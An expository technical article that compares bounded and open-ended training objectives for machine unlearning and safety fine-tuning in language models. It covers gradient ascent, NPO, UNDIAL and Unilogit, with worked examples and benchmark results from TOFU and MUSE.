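# Bounded targets and open-ended pressure in safety fine-tuning

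## What it means for a training objective to have an endpoint

Safety fine-tuning is extra training that developers give a language model after it has learned to write, to stop unwanted behaviour such as reciting a private address from the training data, explaining how to culture a pathogen, or abusing the user. The developers choose an objective, which is a number that depends on the model's outputs. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to improve that number. The developers hope this will remove the unwanted behaviour without changing anything else.

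A training objective has an endpoint if there is a behaviour at which it reaches its best possible value and the training signal is zero. "Give this answer 5% of the time" has an endpoint, while "give this answer less often" is open-ended, because less is always possible. In *H2DF*, a paper on making models forget text, Yao (2026) argues that forgetting should be "a calibrated region, not an infinite direction". The difference matters because a model uses the same weights for everything it writes, so training can't change one behaviour and leave the rest alone. If the pressure continues after the unwanted answer has gone, it changes the model's other behaviours.

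### Probabilities, losses and gradient steps

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens, given the tokens before it. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* therefore treats a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of tokens.

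The network computes each token's probability from a logit, a raw score that can be any real number. It exponentiates the logits and divides the results by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to one. Because the exponential of a real number is never zero, a token keeps some probability however low its logit falls. Only a logit of minus infinity would reduce the probability to zero, and no network with finite weights can produce one.

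A loss is a number that training lowers. In ordinary training, it is the negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text it should have predicted. The loss is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9, and about 4.6 if it was 0.01. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and a gradient step moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In plain gradient descent, the step is larger when the slope is steeper, and the weights don't move when the slope is zero.

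Before fine-tuning, developers usually save a frozen copy of the model, called the reference model, and measure later changes against it. They also track entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is and equals minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm. With natural logarithms, entropy is 0 when a model gives one answer with certainty and about 0.69 when it splits evenly between two.

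### Distance between two distributions

The usual measure of how far one distribution lies from another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs x. It is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise, and its value depends on which distribution comes first.

Suppose that on a certain prompt a model has only two options, an unwanted output and a refusal, and gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The developers want 0.05 and 0.95. The KL divergence from model to target, known as reverse KL, is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.05) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.95), which is 2.38. From target to model, known as forward KL, it is 0.05 × log(0.05/0.9) + 0.95 × log(0.95/0.1), which is 1.99. These values are similar, but if the developers tighten the target to one unwanted output in ten thousand, reverse KL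 rises to 7.96 while forward KL rises only to 2.30. If the target probability of the unwanted output is exactly zero, reverse KL is infinite and forward KL is still 2.30.

Reverse KL weights each log-ratio by the model's probability, so it penalises the model for putting probability where the target has little. Forward KL weights by the target's probability, so it penalises the model for missing what the target covers. This difference changes what training produces when there are many good answers instead of one refusal. According to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), minimising reverse KL tends to concentrate a model on a single cluster of answers, while forward KL spreads it over all of them but requires samples from the target, which are generally impractical to get.

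Dymetman (2026) explains the consequence of that infinite value in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. Standard language models give every sequence some probability, so even nearly perfect ones are infinitely far, in reverse KL, from a target that rules out bad outputs entirely. The divergence therefore cannot rank one model against another. The target is a sensible description of what the developers want, but training cannot reach it.

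### A floor, a reachable minimum and a fading push

Writers on fine-tuning call objectives "bounded", "stable" or "saturating" on the strength of three properties that are easy to run together.

A loss may have a floor, a value it can never go below. Gradient ascent, which raises the prediction loss on the text to be removed, has no floor. It amounts to minimising log p, where p is the probability of that text, and log p falls towards minus infinity as p approaches zero. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) attributes the gibberish that such training produces to the missing floor, since nothing in the loss rewards preserving the original model.

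A training objective has an endpoint when its loss has a reachable minimum, meaning that some model the network can represent has the lowest possible loss. A lower bound alone is not enough, because the loss can approach the bound without ever reaching it, as 1/x approaches zero when x grows.

Finally, the gradient on the unwanted output may shrink towards zero as the output disappears. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this "token-saturating" in *Crossing the Margin Cliff*. Their formal definition requires the slope of the loss with respect to a token's logit to stay below some function of the token's probability that goes to zero when the probability does.

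An objective can have a lower bound, and a gradient that shrinks as the loss approaches it, and still have no minimum that training can reach. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) analyses an example: logistic regression, a simple classifier, on data that a straight boundary can split without error. The loss cannot go below zero, but no finite weights bring it to zero, because doubling the weights of a perfect classifier always makes it more confident and lowers the loss again. The weights therefore grow without limit, though slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps.

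In their main theorem, Soudry and colleagues prove that the weight vector grows without limit while its direction converges to the one that gives the widest margin between the two classes. Open-ended training can therefore still settle on a direction, which can be worked out in advance. That direction depends on the training algorithm, and they note that switching to another optimiser, such as Adam, changes it.

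A reachable minimum is not always a good place to end up. One way to make a model forget an answer is to maximise the entropy of its predictions, but the endpoint of that objective is the uniform distribution, where every token in the vocabulary is equally likely and the model writes noise. *BLADE* (2026) also raises entropy, but clamps the entropy term below its maximum so that the objective stops pushing before the predictions become uniform. It proves that both the clamped loss and its gradient are bounded.

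### One logit under three objectives

A model with a single adjustable number, the logit z, illustrates all of this. The unwanted output has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and a refusal has probability 1 − p. Training starts at p = 0.9, where z is about 2.2. The push is the slope of the loss with respect to z, so a positive push lowers both z and p.

Gradient ascent minimises log p, and its push is 1 − p. Negative preference optimization (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) modifies gradient ascent to slow it down. It multiplies the push by a weight, 2p^β / (p^β + r^β), where r is the reference model's probability for the output and β is a setting. With β = 1 and r = 0.9, the push becomes (1 − p) × 2p / (p + 0.9). The third objective is cross-entropy to a target of 0.05, and its push is p − 0.05. Cross-entropy is forward KL plus the entropy of the target, which is constant, so lowering one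 lowers the other.

| p | Gradient ascent | Negative preference optimization | Cross-entropy to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

Gradient ascent pushes against the unwanted output weakly when the model is almost certain to produce it and hardest when the model has almost stopped producing it, which is the reverse of what is needed. Negative preference optimization starts with the same push, which strengthens for a while and then weakens, but never reaches zero or changes sign. Only cross-entropy to the target reverses its push. If the probability of the unwanted output falls below 0.05, training raises it again.

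After a thousand steps of size 1, gradient ascent takes z to about −990, where p has more than four hundred zeros after the decimal point. Negative preference optimization takes z to about −7.7, where p is 0.0005, and z is still falling. Under cross-entropy, z settles at −2.94, where p is 0.05, and another thousand steps would leave it there. Zhang and colleagues prove the general version of the first two results for logistic models. They show that the drift is linear in the number of steps under gradient ascent and logarithmic under negative preference optimization, their method. They also report that their method is much more stable than gradient ascent in real language models.

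The arithmetic assumes plain gradient descent, but most experiments in this field use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. If every gradient shrinks together, AdamW undoes much of the shrinking. A shrinking gradient probably protects a model best when another term in the loss, such as ordinary training on a retain set of text the model should still handle well, keeps its strength and comes to dominate the updates.

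The other qualification is that a target distribution provides a reachable endpoint only if it gives every outcome some probability. If the target is 0 instead of 0.05, the push under cross-entropy equals p. It starts at 0.9 and shrinks as p falls, but it never reverses, so z keeps decreasing forever at a logarithmic rate, as in the logistic regression of Soudry and colleagues. Training a model with cross-entropy to reproduce one fixed refusal word for word is an ordinary example, because the target distribution contains zeros.

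Researchers disagree about whether developers should want the push to fade. Yin and colleagues tested fourteen unlearning methods by fine-tuning the treated models on twenty of the forgotten examples, and for every method this brought back a good deal of other forgotten material. They attribute this fragility to where the methods stop. Once a fading objective has made a token unlikely, it exerts almost no force, and the retain term holds the model at a point where the forgotten answer is still easier to recover than in a model that never saw it. Their remedy adds pressure that does not fade as the token's probability falls. This made the forgetting considerably harder to undo, and the main drawback was worse performance on the text to be kept. The finding is stronger evidence against stopping too early than against stopping at all, since their added term is itself tied to a reference and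 they reject pure gradient ascent because it diverges.

### Placing the main objectives

Objectives built on preferences and rewards can also have an endpoint or lack one. Direct preference optimization trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and widens the gap between their log-probabilities relative to the reference model. Its loss is logistic in that gap, so widening the gap always lowers the loss. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) relays the concern that the method can therefore converge to deterministic answers. Identity preference optimization replaces the logistic loss with a squared error around a fixed gap of 1/(2τ), where τ is a setting. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the best model then keeps exactly that margin over the reference. This endpoint fixes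 the gap between the two answers but not the probability of either.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a scorer rates it, and training raises the expected rating. If the rating is 1 for a refusal and 0 for the unwanted output, the push in the one-logit example is p(1 − p), which fades but never reverses. Dymetman shows that when more than one answer is acceptable, infinitely many distributions achieve the perfect score, from one that repeats a single valid answer to one that keeps the full variety of the original model. Subtracting a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model leaves a single optimum, and *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that this optimum gives every output some probability. In the example, a penalty weight of about 0.195 again puts the optimum at p = 0.05.

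The table takes each objective by itself, without a retain term.

| Objective | Floor under the loss | Reachable minimum | Push once the unwanted output is rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | No | No | Near full strength |
| Negative preference optimization | Yes | No | Fades |
| Cross-entropy to one fixed answer | Yes | No | Fades |
| Cross-entropy to a target without zeros | Yes | Yes, the target | Reverses below the target |
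| Loss band with an upper and a lower limit | Yes | Yes, in or near the band | Reverses above the band |
| Direct preference optimization | Yes | No, unless labels conflict | Fades as the gap widens |
| Identity preference optimization | Yes | Yes, a fixed gap | Reverses beyond the gap |
| Right-or-wrong reward alone | Yes | No | Fades |
| Reward with a KL penalty | Yes, if the reward is bounded | Yes, one distribution | Reverses below the optimum |

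"Reachable" in the table means the optimum needs no infinite logits. A real network may still be unable to represent the optimum, a possibility that Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) raise for targets of this type in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If it is, training can at best approximate the optimum.

Three criteria help to judge how much these differences matter in practice. One is collapse, a word used for two kinds of damage that can occur separately. Zhang and colleagues mean a drastic loss of general ability, while Korbak and colleagues mean a loss of variety, with the model producing a few high-scoring texts over and over.

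The second is over-optimisation. Developers rarely have a direct measure of what they want, so they train on a proxy reward, such as the score from another model that imitates human raters. Lambert describes how real quality typically improves with the proxy for a time, then declines while the proxy keeps rising. An endpoint only limits how far the model follows the proxy, so it offers no protection if the designers derived it from a bad one.

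The last criterion is predictability, or how well anyone can say before a training run where the model will finish. An objective with an endpoint should have a clear advantage here, because its designers can write down the intended result. Korbak and colleagues separate two ways the result can still be wrong. The target may not capture what people want, or training may not reach the target. Yao's experiments show the second problem. His method uses similar texts that the model never trained on to set a target band for the loss on each text to be forgotten. Training raises the loss towards the band and reverses direction if the loss goes above it. In one run on news articles, 30% of the forget examples had nevertheless overshot the band at step 40, and 56% at step 50. Across three random seeds, Yao's selection rule picked checkpoints with forget losses of 1.53, 0.96 and 1.53, and at the 0.96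 checkpoint 93% of the examples had not yet reached the band.

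## Maximising the loss on unwanted text

Developers sometimes need to remove what a trained model learned from particular documents, because someone has demanded the deletion of private data or because the documents are copyrighted or dangerous. This is called machine unlearning. Zhang and colleagues define its goal as a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on those documents, known as the forget set. Retraining from scratch on the rest of the data, the retain set, would produce exactly that model, but doing so for each request costs too much. Unlearning methods instead try to approximate the retrained model by briefly fine-tuning the existing one.

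The goal therefore has an endpoint, the behaviour of the retrained model. The oldest and simplest method for reaching it does not.

### Running training backwards

Gradient ascent takes ordinary training steps on the examples in the forget set and flips the sign of each one. Written as a loss to minimise, it is

L_GA = E[ log p(y|x) ],

where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to answer y after prompt x, and E is the average over the forget set. If descent on these examples put the information into the weights, the reasoning goes, ascent on them should take it out again.

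Gradient ascent does not neatly reverse training. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) points out that a model's final weights depend on the whole path that training took. Ascent from those weights follows a new path, and it can raise the loss on a text without removing the internal representations that encode it. Ascent also includes no information about where the original training started, so it gives no sign of when the text's effect on the model has been undone.

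The previous section showed that the push on the unwanted output approaches full strength as that output disappears. With a full vocabulary, a step of gradient ascent on a token with probability p lowers that token's logit in proportion to 1 − p and raises every other token's logit in proportion to the other token's own probability. When p is close to zero, each step still moves the logits by nearly the full amount, and most of the increase goes to whichever token is already most probable. This may partly explain why models often repeat words or write gibberish after gradient ascent. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) notes that the loss can always rise further, either because the target's logit falls or because the other logits grow.

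Zhang and colleagues' theorem about the speed of this drift concerns logistic regression with two classes. It assumes that the forget set has no more examples than the inputs have dimensions, and that the examples point in nearly perpendicular directions. The measure of drift is how far the logits of the forget examples have moved from their starting values. After t steps of size η on n examples, the drift under gradient ascent is of order

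ηt / √n,

while under negative preference optimization (NPO) it is of order

√n · log(1 + cηt/n),

where c is a constant. Late in training, running ten times as long multiplies the first quantity by ten and adds only a fixed amount to the second. Zhang and colleagues think some divergence is probably unavoidable, since unlearning has to undo an optimisation, and they blame the collapse on its speed. The theorem covers a linear model with no retain loss, so it explains the mechanism better than it predicts what a language model will do.

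### Negative preference optimization

NPO comes from direct preference optimization (DPO). Write y_w for the preferred answer to a prompt, y_l for the rejected one, p for the model's probability of an answer, r for the reference model's, and σ(t) for 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The DPO loss is

L_DPO = −(1/β) E[ log σ( β log(p(y_w)/r(y_w)) − β log(p(y_l)/r(y_l)) ) ].

An answer in the forget set is a rejected answer with no preferred partner. Zhang and colleagues delete the y_w term and double the scale, which leaves

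L_NPO = −(2/β) E[ log σ( −β log(p/r) ) ] = (2/β) E[ log( 1 + (p/r)^β ) ].

The gradient of this loss is the gradient of ascent multiplied by the weight from the previous section, 2p^β / (p^β + r^β). The weight is 1 at the start, when the model and the reference agree, and falls as the answer becomes less likely than it was, at a rate controlled by β. With β = 0.1, if training has halved the probability of every token in a 40-token answer, the weight has dropped to 0.12. For a 10-token answer, the weight is still 0.67, because p is a product over tokens and halving 10 of them reduces it much less than halving 40.

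As β approaches zero, the weight approaches 1 for every value of p. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in this limit, the NPO gradient becomes the one used in gradient ascent, and the two losses differ only by terms that don't depend on the model. Gradient ascent is therefore the limiting case of NPO in which the weight doesn't shrink as p falls.

The NPO loss cannot go below 0, and it equals 0 only when the probability of the unwanted text is 0. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) says the weight prevents the unbounded optimisation of plain ascent. This is true of the loss value and the step size, but every step on a forgotten answer still lowers that answer's probability. Long runs can still do serious damage. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) saw a model's general performance score fall from 0.76 to 0.11 under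 NPO.

Several variants change what the fading depends on. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) explains that after many epochs (passes through the data) NPO is comparing the model with a stale reference, a problem that reference-free versions address. One of these, SimNPO, drops r, divides log p by the number of tokens in the answer and subtracts a constant δ:

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) E[ log σ( −(β/|y|) log p − δ ) ].

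Dividing by the length |y| removes the difference between long and short answers in the example above, but the optimum is still at p = 0.

Unlikelihood training is an older loss whose push also fades as the probability p of an unwanted token falls. It minimises −log(1 − p) for each such token, so the push on that token's logit equals p. Under ascent, by contrast, the push grows as p falls. Unlikelihood training meets Yin and colleagues' definition of a token-saturating loss, and its minimum, like NPO's, is at probability zero. In the one-logit example, a thousand steps would take p from 0.9 to about 0.001.

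Fading losses can fade at very different rates. According to Yin and colleagues, NPO's push shrinks roughly in proportion to p^β. If p falls a thousandfold, the push of unlikelihood training also falls a thousandfold, but NPO's push with β = 0.1 only roughly halves. With a small β, NPO can therefore behave much like gradient ascent for a long stretch of training.

### The TOFU experiments

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors. GPT-4 invented the authors, so a model can only have learned about them from the benchmark. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 authors and then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them. For comparison, they trained another copy on only the authors to be kept.

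They scored forgetting by comparing the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models. A truth ratio measures how probable a correct answer is under a model relative to similarly worded wrong ones. The "forget quality" is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A value near 1 means that the test detects no difference between the models, and Zhang and colleagues count anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. The test detects differences more easily with more data, so this threshold is harder to reach when forgetting 10% of the authors (400 questions) than when forgetting 1% (40 questions). A separate score, model utility, covers the remaining fictitious authors, real authors and general facts.

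When forgetting 1% of the authors, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth gradient step and then got drastically worse, with or without a retain loss. When forgetting 5% or 10%, its forget quality peaked below 0.05 and then fell to almost zero.

The rise and fall make sense because the score measures how closely a model matches the retrained one. The retrained model never learned the facts about the missing authors, but it still gives a plausible true answer some ordinary probability. Gradient ascent lowers the true answer's probability to around that level, then continues without slowing. A model that has pushed the true answer far below its wrong alternatives is as easy to tell from the retrained model as one that still knows the answer.

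When 5% of the data was to be forgotten, only NPO variants achieved a forget quality above 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss did so while keeping most of the model's utility. Zhang and colleagues plotted every method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. If anything, this favours gradient ascent, because developers without a retrained model for comparison could not find that peak. They note that gradient ascent needs early stopping in practice, but that the right stopping time varies from case to case with no discernible pattern. The forget quality of the NPO methods instead levelled off after several epochs.

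NPO with a retain loss was also the only method to pass when the forget set grew to 20% and 30% of the authors. At 50%, it scored about 0.001 with the default settings, but passed after Zhang and colleagues raised the weight of the retain loss to 5. With a weight of 12, it passed even at 90%. They also tracked the KL divergence between each model and the original on the forget set, a quantity that some earlier work had maximised. A larger divergence did not indicate better forgetting, since it grew very large under gradient ascent but settled at a moderate level under NPO, which gave wrong but fluent answers.

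These results date from 2024. They established that slowing the drift helps, but they come from one model and one invented data set.

### What a retain loss can and cannot repair

In the 10% task, Zhang and colleagues increased the weight of the retain loss (the term for ordinary training on the retain set) from 0 to 5. Utility rose throughout, while forget quality rose up to a weight of about 2 and then declined. Their explanation is that the retain loss preserves grammar and the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the specific fact, so the model ends up closer to the retrained one. The later decline would follow if the retain loss had begun to outweigh the NPO loss.

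Adding a retain loss helps gradient ascent less than it helps NPO. In a synthetic classification task with 200 examples to forget and 1,000 to keep, Zhang and colleagues found that ascent with a retain loss still drifted steadily away from the retrained model on the examples to be kept, while NPO with a retain loss stabilised. *UNO* (2025) shows the same failure in a model that generates handwritten digits. After 49 steps meant to remove the digit 1, the model had also lost all the other digits, even though training included descent steps on them.

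One reason is that the forget and retain sets usually overlap. In the 10% version of TOFU, Yin and colleagues found that about 44% of the distinct two-word sequences in the forget set also occur in the retain set. Zhou and colleagues tried to avoid the overlap by having ChatGPT-4 mark the words in each answer that carry the unwanted information, and applying NPO only to those. Utility still fell by 74%, and the model got worse at predicting the ordinary words even though the loss no longer targeted them. Training on the ordinary words slowed the damage. Zhou and colleagues reduced it further by replacing NPO with a loss on the unwanted words' raw logits, so that training could no longer make a word improbable by raising the logits of all the others.

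The overlap can also make forgetting by ascent wrong in principle. In *Ascent Fails to Forget*, Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025) consider a forget set drawn at random from the training data. A model retrained without those examples should do about as well on them as on other unseen data. With 1,000 forgotten examples, their bound gives a chance of under 1.4% that the two accuracies differ by five percentage points or more. If the model generalises well, correct unlearning should therefore leave it with high accuracy on the forget set, and an objective that drives accuracy down moves the model away from that result.

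They tested this on image classifiers by comparing the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. Across settings, ascent with or without descent on the retain set mostly either left the model near its starting point or broke it. Some runs that removed just ten random images appeared to succeed, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time. The model also seems to unlearn different examples at different rates, so a single stopping point might not suit all of them. For logistic regression on correlated data, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that ascent combined with descent can settle on a model further from the retrained one than the original was. For some sizes of forget set, stopping early does not help, because even the first steps move the model away from the retrained one.

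Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, work out when ascent overpowers descent. They approximate the loss around the trained model as a bowl. Its shape is given by the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that records how sharply the loss curves in each direction. If w is the model's displacement from the bottom of the bowl, each step is

w_(k+1) = w_k − η[ (1 − α) H_R w_k − α H_F w_k ],

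where H_R and H_F are the Hessians of the retain and forget examples in the current batch, and α is the weight on ascent.

Suppose first that every batch contains all the data. The formula then implies that if α times the forget set's curvature exceeds 1 − α times the retain set's curvature in any direction, displacement in some direction grows exponentially. A retain loss therefore does not prevent movement in directions where it is flat, and a network with far more weights than its retain data can determine is likely to have many such directions. Developers may not notice this movement because it barely changes the retain loss, but it can still damage abilities that the retain set does not sample.

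Real training uses small random batches, and the resulting noise can push the model out of the bowl even when the averages favour staying. Chang and Khanna prove that the expected squared displacement grows without limit if

λ_max(D) ≥ √2 σ / ( η [ (1 − α) n_f √(n_r/B − 1) + α n_r √(n_f/B − 1) ] ).

D is a weighted average of the retain and forget Hessians, λ_max(D) is its sharpest curvature, n_r and n_f are the sizes of the two sets, and B is the batch size. σ now stands for coherence, which is high when different pairs of retain and forget examples curve the loss in the same directions. Large steps and small batches make escape easier, while high coherence makes it harder because ascent and descent then largely cancel and the model stays where it is. A companion theorem shows that no general condition could be much tighter, up to constant factors.

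Chang and Khanna count escape from the bowl as successful unlearning, which is too generous. In one test, they trained a ResNet-18 image classifier to sort pictures into ten classes, adding varying amounts of noise to make it memorise more. After 450 unlearning steps, the average loss on the forget set was 2.5 with the least noise and 5.6 with the most. A classifier that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of 2.3. At 5.6 the network is confidently wrong about the forgotten pictures, which a network that had never seen them should not be. The theory gives a condition for leaving the old solution but doesn't identify where training goes next. The experiments used simulated Hessians and image networks, so the thresholds are untested on language models.

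Some researchers keep ascent but restrain it. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a smaller step size on the forget set than on the retain set, which slows the ascent but sets no point at which it stops.

### Where the methods stand

Later benchmarks have complicated the 2024 findings, largely because some of them penalise a model for forgetting too much. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU using Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, and gave each method 27 tuning trials. It scored how little of the forgotten material remained, how much utility survived, and privacy. The privacy score measures how closely the model resembles a retrained one under membership inference attacks, which try to detect whether a text was in the training data. The overall score is the harmonic mean of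 the three, so one low score sharply reduces it.

The table shows five of the eight methods. RMU pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set towards a random vector, and UNDIAL trains the model towards its own predictions with the unwanted token's logit lowered. The last column comes from Yin and colleagues' relearning tests described in the previous section, which used models of the same size. Lower values are better in that column, and higher values are better in the other two.

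| Method | All three scores (Dorna and colleagues) | Without privacy (Dorna and colleagues) | Overlap with forgotten answers after relearning (Yin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| RMU | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| UNDIAL | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| NPO | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Gradient ascent with retain loss | 0.009 | 0.87 | 0.43 |

Gradient ascent with a retain loss ranks last of eight methods when the ranking includes privacy, but first otherwise. It scored 0.97 for removing the forgotten material. The retrained model, which never saw that material, scored only 0.31 because it can still get some of it right. SimNPO scored 0.32, almost the same as the retrained model. Dorna and colleagues conclude that, for privacy, unlearning should stop once the model has returned to its default behaviour.

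Ascent kept 79% of the original model's utility in this test, so careful tuning can prevent a collapse of general ability, at least at this scale. Ascent still overshot, partly because of the tuning procedure. Dorna and colleagues chose settings by forgetting and utility alone, reasoning that real developers have no retrained model from which to compute the privacy score. That rule favours settings that overshoot, and NPO might have ranked higher under a different rule.

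SimNPO and RMU lead the combined ranking, but they were among the easiest of Yin and colleagues' fourteen methods to reverse by relearning, while plain NPO was among the hardest. All fourteen also missed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality, and the best scored about 0.001. NPO's 2024 success at forgetting 10% of the authors evidently does not carry over to every model and set-up.

Results on the larger Llama-3.1-8B are similarly mixed. *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) averages utility and forgetting on the 10% task into a score out of 100. With a KL term on the retain set, gradient ascent scores 28, NPO 61 and the paper's own method 74. The paper classes ascent and NPO as "divergence-based", and methods that train towards a stated behaviour as "convergence-based". NPO beat three of the five convergence-based methods, so training towards a target does not guarantee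 a better result. In *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), NPO retained less utility than RMU (0.49 against 0.99 on the retain set) but leaked less about the forgotten authors when questioned indirectly (3.2 against 14.6).

NPO is now a standard baseline, and newer methods usually beat it in their own papers. For example, *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method got the best combined TOFU score in the OpenUnlearning software, ahead of NPO, SimNPO and RMU. No single ranking seems trustworthy yet, because the order depends so much on whether a benchmark penalises overshooting and whether it tests for relearning.

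### The case for leaving the replacement open

Gradient ascent and NPO have a practical advantage over methods with a stated target. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* notes that NPO does not require developers to specify what the model should answer instead. Developers can usually identify the text they want removed, such as an address or a passage from a novel. It is much harder to know what a model that never saw that text would have written, because finding out requires the expensive retraining they were trying to avoid.

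A poorly chosen replacement answer also does harm. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to answer "I don't know" about the forgotten authors tended to give similar replies to commonsense questions. Models trained using NPO with a retain loss kept the usual form of the answer but changed the fact.

Even when the training objective doesn't specify a replacement for the forgotten answer, the probability taken from that answer has to go to other outputs. In the examples in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, the unlearned model responds fluently with the wrong name. That is acceptable for an invented author, and roughly what a retrained model would do, but a confident fabrication about a real person's medical history could be worse than a refusal.

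Not having to specify replacement text is a weaker argument for unlimited pressure than it seems, because a bounded target can offer the same convenience. Yao's loss band names no replacement and specifies only how improbable the forgotten text should become. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) proposes a method based on gradient descent and proves that its loss does not diverge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* reports that such alternatives unlearn roughly as well as ascent, without the instability.

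## Training toward a specified output distribution

Gradient ascent and NPO don't specify what the model should write in place of the unwanted text. The alternative is to specify a full probability distribution for the next token and train the model to match it by ordinary gradient descent. Choosing this target is hard because the obvious one, the output of a retrained model, takes too much compute to produce.

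Researchers have tried several substitute targets: the model's own predictions with one token suppressed, a uniform distribution, average predictions on unseen data, a fixed refusal, and a random pattern of internal activations.

### Suppressing one token

*UNDIAL* (Dong, Lin et al., 2024) builds the target from the original model's predictions. At each position in the unwanted text, a frozen copy of the model computes its logits. The method subtracts a constant γ from the logit of the token that comes next in the text, leaves the other logits unchanged, and converts the result into probabilities. Training then minimises the forward KL between this target and the model's predictions.

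Subtracting γ from a logit multiplies that token's weight by e^(−γ) before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. If the original probability was p₀, the target probability is

p₀e^(−γ) / (1 − p₀ + p₀e^(−γ)),

and the other tokens keep their proportions to one another. Suppose a model has memorised that someone lives on Elm Street, and only three tokens could come next.

| Next token | Original model | Target, γ = 3 | Target, γ = 10 | First push, γ = 3 |
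|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.0004 | 0.59 |
| Oak | 0.08 | 0.55 | 0.80 | −0.47 |
| Mill | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.20 | −0.12 |

With γ = 3, e^(−γ) is about 0.05, so Elm's weight shrinks from 0.90 to 0.045. The three weights now add up to 0.145, and dividing each by that sum gives the target probabilities. The push on each logit is the model's probability minus the target probability. Elm's push starts at 0.59, reaches zero when Elm's probability is 0.31, and reverses if the probability falls below that.

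The formula also implies that increasing γ has little effect once it is large. Oak and Mill can never rise above 0.80 and 0.20, so γ = 30 gives almost the same target as γ = 10. A given γ suppresses the most firmly memorised tokens the least, which is a problem when γ is small. If Elm had started at 0.999, γ = 3 would leave it at 0.98, and the model would still recite the address.

*Unilogit* (Vasilev, Herold and colleagues, 2025) removes γ. It sets the unwanted token's probability to 1/|V|, where |V| is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and divides the rest among the other tokens in their existing proportions. In the example, Elm gets 0.33, Oak 0.53 and Mill 0.13. With a realistic vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, Elm would get about 0.00003. *Unilogit* also uses reverse KL and recomputes the target at every step from the current model instead of the original one.

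Recomputing the target leaves the endpoint less constrained. The target copies the current model's proportions for every token except Elm, so the loss is zero whenever Elm's probability is 1/|V|, regardless of how the probabilities of Oak and Mill have changed. Each step raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, as gradient ascent does, so Oak's probability grows relative to Mill's and no later step corrects this. UNDIAL's frozen target would correct it. Unilogit usually includes a retain term that keeps the model close to its original predictions on other text, which should limit the drift.

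Vasilev and colleagues defend the moving target with a measurement. On 100 passages to be forgotten, they computed the KL divergence between each method's targets and the predictions of a retrained model. UNDIAL's targets were no closer to the retrained model than the original model was, while Unilogit's got closer as training went on. Vasilev and colleagues conclude that targets built only from the original model cannot get closer. This is too strong as a general claim, because if the retrained model gave Elm 0.31, Oak 0.55 and Mill 0.14, UNDIAL with γ = 3 would match it exactly. They acknowledge that a carefully tuned γ might do better, but the same γ would have to suit every passage.

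Dong and colleagues made the target more selective in another way, by applying the loss only to nouns and names, which a parser can find automatically. This improved the trade-off between forgetting and text quality.

### UNDIAL in long runs and at high strength

Training curves provide the clearest evidence that an endpoint matters. Dong and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B to forget a set of BBC News articles from MUSE, an unlearning benchmark that includes reference models that already behave as desired. They tracked the KL divergence from those references on the forget and retain sets.

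Gradient ascent and NPO both ended in collapse of general ability, though NPO took longer. NPO's curve on the forget set stayed flat at first, improved briefly and then got rapidly worse, so a developer would have had to stop at almost exactly the right moment. UNDIAL's curve fell in far fewer steps and then levelled off, which made the stopping time unimportant. It did so at two learning rates a factor of ten apart and with γ set to 2, 4, 8 or 16. The choice of target still mattered, because larger values of γ did more damage on the retain set, even though values of 2, 4 and 8 ended at a similar distance on the forget set.

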